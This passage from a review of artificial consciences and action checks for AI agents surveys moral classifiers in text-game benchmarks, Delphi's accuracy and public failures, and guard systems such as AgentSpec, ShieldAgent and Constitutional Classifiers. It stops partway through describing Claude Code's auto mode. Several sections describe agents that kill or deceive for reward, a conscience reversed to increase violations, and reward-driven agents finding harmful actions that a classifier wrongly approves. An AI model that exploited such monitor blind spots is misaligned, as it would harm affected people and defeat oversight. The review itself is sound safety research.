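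Adding policy shaping to GALAD did not help further, perhaps because the shaping relied on a smaller version of Delphi and so repeated much the same judgements. With the reward penalty, progress fell by about a third and harm rose. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think that penalties make the agent pursue two goals at once and add noise to its training. They also reversed Delphi's verdicts, so that the small model learned to suggest bad commands. The resulting agent's harm score was 2.20, slightly lower than that of the agent with no conscience, and it earned about as many points. This fits the evidence from the random player that most harm in these games comes from clumsy play.

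### Choosing from a list: MACHIAVELLI

In 2023 Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses actions from a short list instead of typing commands, so agents get much further. In one scene, a masked enemy, Sir Percy Renfrew, aims his rifle at a friend who has come to the player's rescue. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab the rifle or kick his legs away. One of the game's achievements is to eliminate Renfrew, so an agent trained only on achievements learns to shoot.

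The labels cover three broad categories: 13 kinds of violation, including killing, deception and spying; harm to other characters' wellbeing; and the pursuit of power. Pan and colleagues trained an agent with an artificial conscience that deducts from an action's Q-value for each category.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) compares the published results by kind of violation. With the conscience, the agent improved in ten of the 13 kinds but got worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the everyday scenarios in ETHICS do not clearly mark white lies and lies of omission as wrong, in which case the classifier could not discourage them. They add that betrayal may sometimes have been the better choice, but they could not check this without the data.

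Pan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 agents that had no separate classifier. They told these agents to behave morally and gave them a list of rules against lying, stealing and harming others. The instruction improved behaviour in every category except deception, where the agents did slightly worse. The agents did best when also told not to care about achievements, some of which require cruelty.

Swoboda and Lauwaert conclude that a machine can embody moral values, because its design gives good reason to expect decisions that fit them. The results support this on average over many games, but less well for honesty, one of the values Swoboda and Lauwaert name, since both methods either slightly increased deception or failed to reduce it.

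### Steering an agent after training

Pan and colleagues' conscience acts during training, so a change in the norms means training the agent again. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, avoid this by training the agent only to earn points and correcting its choices while it plays. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation. It receives the text of the scene as well as the action, which removes one of the main weaknesses of 2021. The final probability of an action is a mixture:

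$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

*P*<sub>classifier</sub> is high for the actions that look least like a violation. The agent alone determines the action at α = 0, and the classifier alone determines it at α = 1.

Unlike the deduction of 10 points, a mixture cannot ban an action unless α is 1. If the agent would shoot Renfrew 90 per cent of the time and the classifier gives that action 2 per cent, then at α = 0.5 the agent still shoots him 46 per cent of the time. The mixture also alters harmless choices, which a threshold would leave alone. If a scene offers three harmless options, the classifier might give each of them a third, and at the same α the probability of the agent's favourite drops from 90 to about 62 per cent.

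Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten games. A violation score of 100 means the agent committed as many violations as a player who chooses at random.

| Agent | Points earned (%) | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| 2023 conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
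| Mixture, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

For the mixtures and the oracle, the killing column shows results for an agent steered away from killing, and the deception column shows results for a separate agent steered away from deception. The first two columns average over agents that each had a single target. The 2023 conscience is the same agent in every column, so comparing single violations is somewhat unfair to it.

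Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better than the 2023 conscience does. It produced fewer violations but lost far more points. The 2023 conscience lost 7 per cent of the unrestrained agent's points and eliminated most of the violations that agent committed in excess of the random player's. The equal mixture eliminated the small remainder and lost 47 per cent of the points. At α = 1, the agent earned no more than the random player, because the classifier chose its actions without regard to points.

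The method is more attractive for suppressing one kind of violation in an existing agent. At α = 1, agents steered to avoid killing did it half as often as the random player, and they needed no retraining. But the results varied widely between games, and the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. For physical harm, the paper gives two different scores for the equal mixture, 85 in one table and 104 in another.

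Steering an agent away from one wrong can push it towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, while deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They attribute this to how the games are written, since scenes often offer lying as the alternative to killing. An agent that lies instead of killing has probably improved, but it would score worse on a check that counted only lies.

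The classifiers detected 89.6 per cent of violations on average but raised many false alarms. The figures imply that only about one in nine actions flagged as killing involved a killing, and only about one in 75 flagged as unfair was unfair. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious, and they consider a missed violation worse. That is reasonable in a game, though the lost points suggest that the caution hurt the agent's performance considerably.

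Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method to increase violations. The program minimises each kind of violation when its setting is 0 and maximises it when the setting is 1. They took agents trained with the 2023 conscience, changed the setting to 1 and gave the classifiers a weight of 0.8. The score for killing rose from 102 to 163 and the score for deception from 98 to 162, which is at least as bad as the agent that had never had a conscience. They present this as useful flexibility for cases in which the original training discouraged the wrong things. It also reproduces the reversal that Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated with one line of code on a robot, but in an agent that had already learned to behave better.

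The mechanism is not specific to morality. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) used a personality classifier to steer agents in the Jiminy Cricket games, to find out which traits help a player. It reports main results for only 15 of the 25 games, because in the other ten, agents of every personality scored no points in over 90 per cent of attempts.

### Language models in the same games

Language models get much further. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models play the 25 Jiminy Cricket games for up to 500 steps each, with the whole history of the game as input. They measured progress by story checkpoints instead of points. In half the runs, the model also received Infocom's official hint booklets. No model had an artificial conscience or was told to behave well.

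| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

With hints, GPT-5 finished five of the 25 games. The harm scores add up severity over up to 500 steps, so they aren't comparable with the 2021 averages for episodes of at most 100 steps. The models could also return to any earlier point in the game, so they could easily try something harmful and undo it.

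Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, but Grok 4 did far more harm, both with and without hints. Progress in these games therefore does not determine the amount of harm, and a check could in principle prevent some of it without reducing the agent's progress. Each figure comes from one run of each game, so smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

Phan and colleagues also let several models continue to 800 steps. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress rose only from 23.2 to 25.4 per cent, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. The 2021 agents had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale, earning most of their points early in an episode but doing harm at a steady rate until the end. Stopping an agent once it no longer makes progress would prevent much of this harm without a moral classifier.

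## Tests of moral classifiers without an agent

An agent's harm score in a text adventure depends on the classifier, the commands the agent can choose from and the game's labels. To measure the classifier alone, researchers give it written descriptions of actions and compare its verdicts with people's. Such a test can cover thousands of cases with little effort, but the result depends heavily on who chose the cases and who judged them.

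### The ETHICS dataset

The artificial conscience of 2021 learned from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, which covers justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and commonsense morality. The commonsense part has about 22,000 first-person scenarios. For each one, a model has to predict whether people would say the narrator clearly did something wrong.

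Crowd workers wrote the short scenarios as pairs, one clearly wrong and one not. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. The longer scenarios come from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement. It also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

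This selection raises the score a model can reach, because even a model that always predicts the majority view agrees with only 60 per cent of voters on a post that splits them 60 to 40, compared with 95 per cent on a post that splits them 95 to 5. The scenarios also leave out unusual circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have had a good reason.

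| Model | Commonsense test (% correct) | Hard test (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt | 73.3 | 66.0 |

For the hard test, the team trained two small language models and collected the scenarios they got most wrong. This removes cases that a model can solve from a superficial cue, such as a word that often accompanies wrongdoing. RoBERTa-large, which later became the conscience in the games, scored 27 points lower than on the ordinary test. Part of that drop comes from the method, because one of the two small models was a compressed version of RoBERTa, so the test collected cases that RoBERTa models tend to get wrong. GPT-3, which had no training on the dataset, lost only 7 points and scored higher than RoBERTa-large on the hard test. Neither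 of RoBERTa-large's scores predicts how it would do in a real kitchen, where nobody has selected the cases to be easier or harder.

### Delphi's training and accuracy

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, the model that Ammanabrolu's team later used to train GALAD. Delphi takes any short description of an action and returns a verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

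In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples that they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 87 per cent of these come from one collection of 292,000 rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about everyday situations, for instance that it is rude to run the blender at 5 a.m. A program turned each rule into several examples by rephrasing it as a question, adding background or reversing the verdict to make a false statement. Delphi is therefore based on far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements.

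| Test | Delphi (%) | GPT-3 with 30 examples (%) | Always the commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an action good, optional or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Label an action bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Give a verdict in words, rated by people | 91.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Agree or disagree with a moral statement, rated by people | 94.3 | 81.6 | – |

The 92.8 per cent accuracy that Jiang and colleagues advertise is the average of the last two rows. Crowd workers saw 1,000 of Delphi's answers in each format and voted on whether they were plausible. This is an easier standard than matching a verdict people reached independently, because seeing an answer can sway the person rating it. The lowest figure, 80.4 per cent, matters less for an action check, because about two thirds of the errors behind it confuse good actions with optional ones, and a check only has to find the bad ones.

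The team also wrote 259 situations by adding or changing context, such as mowing the lawn at night with the neighbours in town or with no neighbours. Delphi got 88.7 per cent of these right, and the better of two GPT-3 versions got 75.4 per cent.

### Four million questions from the public

Visitors to Delphi's website soon found errors that the test set had not revealed. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but not $15 billion. Visitors also obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and then terms that users had to accept before asking anything. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports a milder inconsistency, in which Delphi labeled becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg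 "acceptable".

By the summer of 2022 the Delphi site had received more than four million queries, and Jiang and colleagues published their own list of its errors. Practising the drums was "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat was "okay" if others didn't see it, and so was genocide "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors partly to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions, and note that nothing in the model forces its answers to be consistent. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their admission that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts, such as running a red light in a hurry.

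These examples do not give an error rate, because people were looking for mistakes and shared the worst ones. The team did measure a rate for one kind of error, by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the resulting 8,094 statements, and 6.1 per cent of those about rich, poor or homeless people and similar groups. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may therefore have rejected some of the original statements because it treated them as claims about how the world is.

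### Averaging moral judgements

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) objects to deriving moral norms from people's average judgements, however accurately a model predicts them. The paper recalls a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. Averaging works for an ox because its weight can be measured. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the prejudice as a moral norm.

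The objection holds whether or not moral facts exist. Averaging guesses of an ox's weight helps only if people's errors differ enough to cancel out. If everyone at the fair had believed that brown oxen weigh twice as much as white ones, the average would have been wrong too. Averaging moral judgments fails to remove a shared prejudice for the same reason. The objection has less force against a check that blocks only acts nearly everyone condemns, such as stabbing the butler, but an unpopular minority needs such a check more than the butler does.

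Talat and colleagues also dispute that Delphi merely describes what people believe. A survey might find that 70 per cent of respondents disapprove of an act, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong", which is a judgement about what the user should do. Some of its verdicts are not about morality. For example, it outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than unethical.

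Talat and colleagues also object that nobody can argue with the result. Moral views change through debate, as they did over slavery, but a trained model's verdict comes with no reasons to dispute and no person who answers for it. The crowd workers who supplied the original judgements have no say in the new ones. Talat and colleagues prefer safety devices that need no moral sense, such as seat belts. The shield for the hot-water tank is such a device. A check against theft is harder to build this way because it requires identifying who owns the tablets in the drawer.

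Jiang and colleagues replied in a 2022 revision of their paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They argued that a model can likewise report common beliefs without promoting them, but accepted that no single model can represent every viewpoint at once.

Delphi is comparable to an opinion survey when someone uses it to study opinion, although a survey, unlike Delphi, names its population and shows how far people disagree. The comparison fails once the model steers an agent, a use that Jiang and colleagues themselves cite with approval. An artificial conscience's verdicts determine what the agent may do, so they prescribe conduct whatever the model's developers intended.

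### The 2025 account and a hybrid with coded rules

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues are more guarded in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They describe Delphi as a predictor of judgements by American participants, mostly educated white crowd workers, and write that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethical theory must work "from both ends", with principles of justice correcting patterns in what people believe.

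They tried two ways of adding such corrections. For an improved model, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public site and had crowd workers correct the answers. Many of the queries were about gender, race and other identities. Training on the corrected answers roughly halved the rejections of human rights, from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, combines the classifier with hand-coded rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it proceeds as follows:

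1. It generates paraphrases and splits the sentence into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges the whole sentence, each paraphrase and each part.
3. A separate model infers likely consequences, and coded versions of ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", add their own verdicts.
4. The program marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other, and a solver looks for the final judgement that fits the whole set best.

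Delphi's own verdict on the sentence was neutral, but the solver discarded it as inconsistent with the rest and returned a negative one. The hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on morally charged trick questions from the public site, but 2.0 per cent less accurate on ordinary cases. An engineer can also trace a bad verdict to a particular rule or part of the sentence. But the rule against killing applies only if a trained model has inferred that somebody dies, so the coded rules still depend on learned recognition.

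In the same article, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd's judgements 79.5 per cent of the time, against Delphi's 92.8 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements. The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on well over a million examples from the same sources as the test, while GPT-4 received none. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included 30 examples, so much of GPT-4's deficit may come from unfamiliarity with how these crowd workers label things. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

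### The same case in different words

Hendrycks and colleagues found that their earliest classifiers could change their verdict when only the wording changed, so at least one of the verdicts had to be wrong. BERT-base gave a 55 per cent probability of wrongdoing when the narrator advised "Lauren" to be sterilised to improve the gene pool, but 46 per cent when the woman's name was "Ruth". A check with a threshold of 50 per cent would block the first act and allow the second. RoBERTa-large, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000.

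Small edits change the verdicts of larger models less often. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgements by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on dilemmas from the Am I the Asshole? forum. Surface edits to the text changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when given the same text again.

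Retelling the same events from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed stable under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A designer who tests a judge only with synonyms and changed punctuation would therefore miss most of this instability. Point of view matters for action checks because the judge relies on a written description, and if the agent writes it, the judge reads the agent's version of events.

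All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be more stable. A stable model can also make poor classifications, since one that classified everything as immoral would never change its output.

Names can matter even more when a model acts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used a published scenario in which a model acting as a trader can profit from inside information. It reports that Llama 3.3 70B broke the rule against insider trading in none of the runs with some company names and in 88.7 per cent of the runs with others. Several other models never broke it, but the experiment cannot show whether they have a firm disposition against insider trading or have learned to refuse this well-known scenario. The same doubt affects tests of judgement. ETHICS has been public since 2020 and its long scenarios come from a popular website, so a recent model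 may have seen both the cases and the verdicts in training.

### Other cultures

The labels in ETHICS come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking crowd workers in India judge each short commonsense test scenario, and the majority matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. The figure is weak evidence that morality varies little between the countries, because they had already removed divisive subjects and scenarios on which their own annotators disagreed. Using majority votes also hides any disagreement within India.

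Delphi can misjudge cultural norms outside the filtered set. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which Jiang and colleagues count as correct. But it also rated eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive. They add that its verdicts match people's views less well in some cultures, including those of non-English-speaking countries. A care robot that used Delphi to check its actions could therefore repeatedly offend a patient at meals without the check intervening.

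### Contested cases and confidence

When reasonable people disagree, no single verdict can match them all. A check could still be useful by detecting the disagreement and referring the case to a human, but its confidence scores would have to be informative. A classifier is calibrated if people condemn about 70 per cent of the actions it scores at 70 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a simpler requirement, that a classifier should be less certain about contested cases than about clear ones. They compared each model's uncertainty on clear-cut forum posts with its uncertainty on about 1,000 posts where the vote split between 40 and 60 per cent. Given one post of each kind, RoBERTa-large was less certain about the contested one 69 per cent of the time, BERT-large 58 per cent and ALBERT-xxlarge 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An engineer who sent only the low-confidence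 cases to a human would therefore leave many disputed ones to the classifier.

Asking a newer model the same question several times may work better. Van Nuenen found that verdicts were least stable on morally ambiguous dilemmas, and that a model's disagreement with itself predicted how often rewording would change its verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model, so self-disagreement accounts for about 14 to 50 per cent of the variation. That makes it useful as a warning, but measuring it requires running the judge several times for each action, and it does not detect a judge that is consistently wrong.

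### Actions chosen for reward

Moral violations may be much more common in a test set than among an agent's actions. The long ETHICS scenarios, for example, are balanced between right and wrong. When violations are rarer, a larger share of the classifier's warnings will be false alarms.

The descriptions also differ. Crowd workers write scenarios so that a reader can judge them, but an agent's command may be only three words long and, as in the games, omit the facts needed to judge the action.

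A more serious difference comes from the way an agent selects its actions. The people who wrote the test scenarios were not trying to get anything past the classifier. An agent that learns from reward keeps whatever pays, including harmful actions that the classifier happens to miss. Suppose the household robot earns more for quick deliveries and there are 20 harmful shortcuts, each of which the check would catch with 90 per cent probability. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut passes is

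$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

An agent that tries every shortcut will probably find one that the classifier wrongly approves, and then use it every time. In practice the classifier's errors are not independent. It may reject all of a group of similar shortcuts, or one innocent-sounding phrase may get all of them approved, as "if it creates jobs" did with Delphi. Visitors to Delphi's website did much the same search by hand, and within days they found verdicts that its test accuracy of 92.8 per cent did not reveal.

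A classifier that scores low on a test set is unlikely to judge an agent's actions well, because it cannot judge even plain cases. A high score shows only that the classifier agrees with the people who labeled the test set, on cases that no agent chose in pursuit of reward. To find out how it would perform as part of an artificial conscience, researchers would have to train an agent against it, collect the actions it approved, and ask people to judge them.

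## Benchmarks and field reports: checks on language-model agents

Checks on language-model agents supply some of this evidence, because they judge actions an agent proposes while working on a task. The agent acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. A check can stop a call before it runs.

Suppose a company stores files for its customers. A support worker tells the company's AI agent, "Free up some space in the Miller account," and the agent proposes to run `rm -r /customers/miller/archive`. The command would permanently delete six years of Miller's invoices.

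Most checks in use treat the deletion as a question of security or company policy, which covers who may delete what and with whose permission. These norms overlap with moral ones, since a careless deletion would harm Miller, but the two differ when someone with authority has a bad motive. If the company's director orders the deletion to hide that the company overcharged her, a check that looks only for authorisation will approve it. The error rates that developers publish therefore mostly measure how well a check enforces permissions.

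### Hand-written rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing rules that a program enforces while the agent is running. In this language, a rule to protect Miller's files could look like this:

```
rule @protect_customer_files
trigger PythonREPL
check
    is_destructive_cmd
    is_customer_folder
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here the agent's attempt to use the tool that runs its code. AgentSpec intercepts the call and evaluates the conditions after "check". Each condition is a short Python function that returns true or false. The first checks for commands such as `rm`, and the second for a path inside the customers' folder. Both return true, so the enforcement makes the agent wait until the worker approves or rejects the deletion. The rule could instead stop the agent, run a prearranged action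 such as a backup, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and have it plan again.

The rule catches only what its conditions detect, so a function that searches for `rm` will miss `shutil.rmtree`, a Python command that also deletes whole folders. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through a program would detect risks more accurately than their checks of its source code.

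Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a benchmark of 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The researchers nevertheless report that AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions. They may have left out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault it had been told to write. Without those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one warning in six was a false alarm, even though every instruction came from a list of risky ones.

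In the category closest to the Miller case, the agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files. This left no deletions to check against the rules, so the category produced no evidence about them.

Wang and colleagues also tested a robot agent on hazardous and safe household tasks. With the rules, it carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the conditions for a piece of code took about 3 milliseconds, while the agent's average run lasted 25 seconds. Waiting for the worker's answer would add far more time.

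To reduce the work of writing rules, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write some from a few examples. Its rules caught 87 per cent of risky code in new cases. Some failed because they protected the files named in the examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad, such as a rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

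Many norms do not fit this format. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the plain-language security rules that programmers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the product's built-in permission rules. An automatic classifier estimated that the built-in rules could enforce 16.6 per cent of the written ones, and human annotators' labels suggested a considerably lower share. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because it does not inspect what a file contains. "Delete a customer's files only if she has asked" would be just as hard to enforce, because the command does not show whether she asked.

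### Guard models that turn policy into checks

A guard model is a second language model that reads a policy in ordinary language and works out what to check. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, have it write a program for each case. Suppose the company's policy is that support staff may read customers' files but only account managers may delete them. The guard receives this policy, a description of the agent, the worker's role and request, and a log of what the agent proposes to do. It then works through four steps:

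1. It picks out the roles and permissions in the policy.
2. It finds the permissions that apply to this worker.
3. It finds in the log that the agent is about to delete Miller's archive.
4. It writes and runs a short program that compares the permissions with the proposed action.

The program denies the action and gives the reason. Letting a program make the comparison prevents some errors that a model makes when it gives a verdict directly. In one test case, a nurse asked a question that required a database she was not allowed to see. A model that was asked for a direct verdict added the database to her list of permissions, apparently because she needed it, whereas GuardAgent's program kept to the list.

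Xiang and colleagues created two test sets. One has 316 questions to a hospital agent, about half of which the person asking had no right to have answered. The other has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as that nobody without a driving licence may rent a car. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model inside GuardAgent | Hospital: missed violations | Hospital: false blocks | Web: missed violations | Web: false blocks |
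|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 of 162 | 0 of 154 | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 162 | 0 of 154 | 6 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

On the web tasks, GPT-4 did worst on a rule about films, music and videos, because it often failed to connect detailed requests with such a broad rule. Both test sets state the user's role, age or licence, so the guard never had to establish who was asking.

Xiang and colleagues also tried writing the policy into the agent's own instructions, with no separate check. The hospital agent, running on GPT-4, refused 91 per cent of the forbidden questions but correctly answered only 3 per cent of the permitted ones. Adding GuardAgent did not reduce the agent's performance on permitted tasks. These results support keeping the check separate from the agent, as the designers of the ethical layer for robots had also argued.

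### Weighing the rules in a long policy

A company policy may run to hundreds of pages. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to divide such documents into individual policies and translate each one into temporal logic, the notation used for formal shields. Further passes split vague rules into concrete ones and merge duplicates. ShieldAgent then groups the rules by the action they concern.

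When the agent is about to delete Miller's archive, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules about deletion. It determines whether each condition in them holds, for example by searching the conversation for a request from Miller. Each rule *r* has a learned weight θ<sub>r</sub>, and the program compares the probabilities of a world in which the agent acts and one in which it does not:

$$
P\propto \exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{obeyed}}\theta_r\Big),\qquad
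\text{permit}\iff P(\text{act})-P(\text{do not act})\ge\varepsilon
$$

Suppose there are two rules for deleting an archive: the account holder must have requested the deletion (weight 2), and a backup must exist (weight 1). There is a backup but no request. Deleting the archive obeys only the backup rule, and leaving it alone obeys both, so the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the deletion if the designer has set ε to 0.

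If Miller had asked for the deletion but there was no backup, the difference would be −0.46. With ε set to −0.5, the deletion would go ahead even though it breaks a rule. Chen and colleagues use weights because some of the extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute could wrongly block many actions. In Arkin's governor, by contrast, a single active prohibition was enough to stop an attack.

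ShieldAgent also lacks the guarantee of a formal shield, despite its logic. A shield's proof holds only if its labels are true, and ShieldAgent relies partly on trained models to determine whether a condition holds. If it mistakes an old e-mail from Miller for a request, it can apply the rules correctly and still approve the wrong deletion.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 3,000 recorded runs by a web agent. They produced the unsafe runs by tampering with either the agent or the websites. The table averages the results for the two kinds of tampering.

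| Check | Correct verdicts (%) | False blocks (%) | Broken rules identified (%) | GPT-4o queries per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o given the whole policy | 74.6 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o asked about every rule in turn | 81.8 | 16.6 | 72.0 | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1 | 12.5 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1 | 4.8 | 90.1 | 10.4 | 32.5 |

Asking about each rule separately catches more violations but also multiplies false alarms, because one wrong answer is enough to flag the whole run. ShieldAgent avoids some of these false alarms by checking only the relevant rules. It still takes half a minute per case, more than 10,000 times as long as AgentSpec takes to evaluate its conditions.

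GuardAgent did considerably worse on this benchmark than on its own hospital questions. Bo Li is an author of both papers, so the comparison is not independent. All these figures come from the developers of one of the systems. The underlying models date from 2024, so current ones may make fewer mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also connected the checks to a working web agent, which received feedback at every step. On GitLab, a site for software projects, ShieldAgent raised the share of completed tasks in which the agent complied with policy from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent. The agent still broke a policy in about half of the tasks it completed.

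### Trained classifiers for text

Anthropic uses trained classifiers to check the text its Claude models produce. The developers write a "constitution", a set of natural-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, generate artificial examples from it, and train the classifiers on these examples. The rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They permit help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

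This norm is clearly important morally, but very narrow. The classifier would let the agent delete Miller's archive because the command has nothing to do with weapons. A company that wanted the same kind of check for deletions would have to write a constitution about deletions and train a new classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from real use. They also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic, they reduced the success rate of attempts to get past the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

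Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost by checking in two stages. If someone trained their system on deletions, it would handle the Miller case as follows. While the model writes the command, a linear probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in any case to produce the text. A probe is a very simple classifier, so it costs almost nothing to run. If its score is low, the command passes. If the score is high, a larger classifier reads the whole exchange, including the worker's request, and the system combines the two scores:

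$$
z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}
$$

It stops the output if *z* is above a threshold. Combining the scores helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which recorded its verdicts alongside normal operation. The probe passed 5.5 per cent of the traffic on to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. The flagged queries include any that the system was right to refuse, so 0.05 per cent is an upper limit on the share of traffic it would have blocked wrongly. The figure does not measure how often the system misjudged dangerous requests. Testers spent 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

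Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent reduction from the earlier 0.38 per cent. The comparison table in the 2026 paper shows a smaller reduction, about a third, because a system of the older type refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. An intermediate version with two stages but no probe refused less than the final system, 0.036 per cent, but needed eight times as much computation. The clearest gain is therefore in efficiency, since the final system adds only about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

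### A classifier that approves actions

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and many had probably stopped reading them carefully. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives mass file deletion as an example of what the classifier looks for.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure, which would deal with the Miller case like this:

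1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the current project. A deletion command is neither, so it goes to the classifier.
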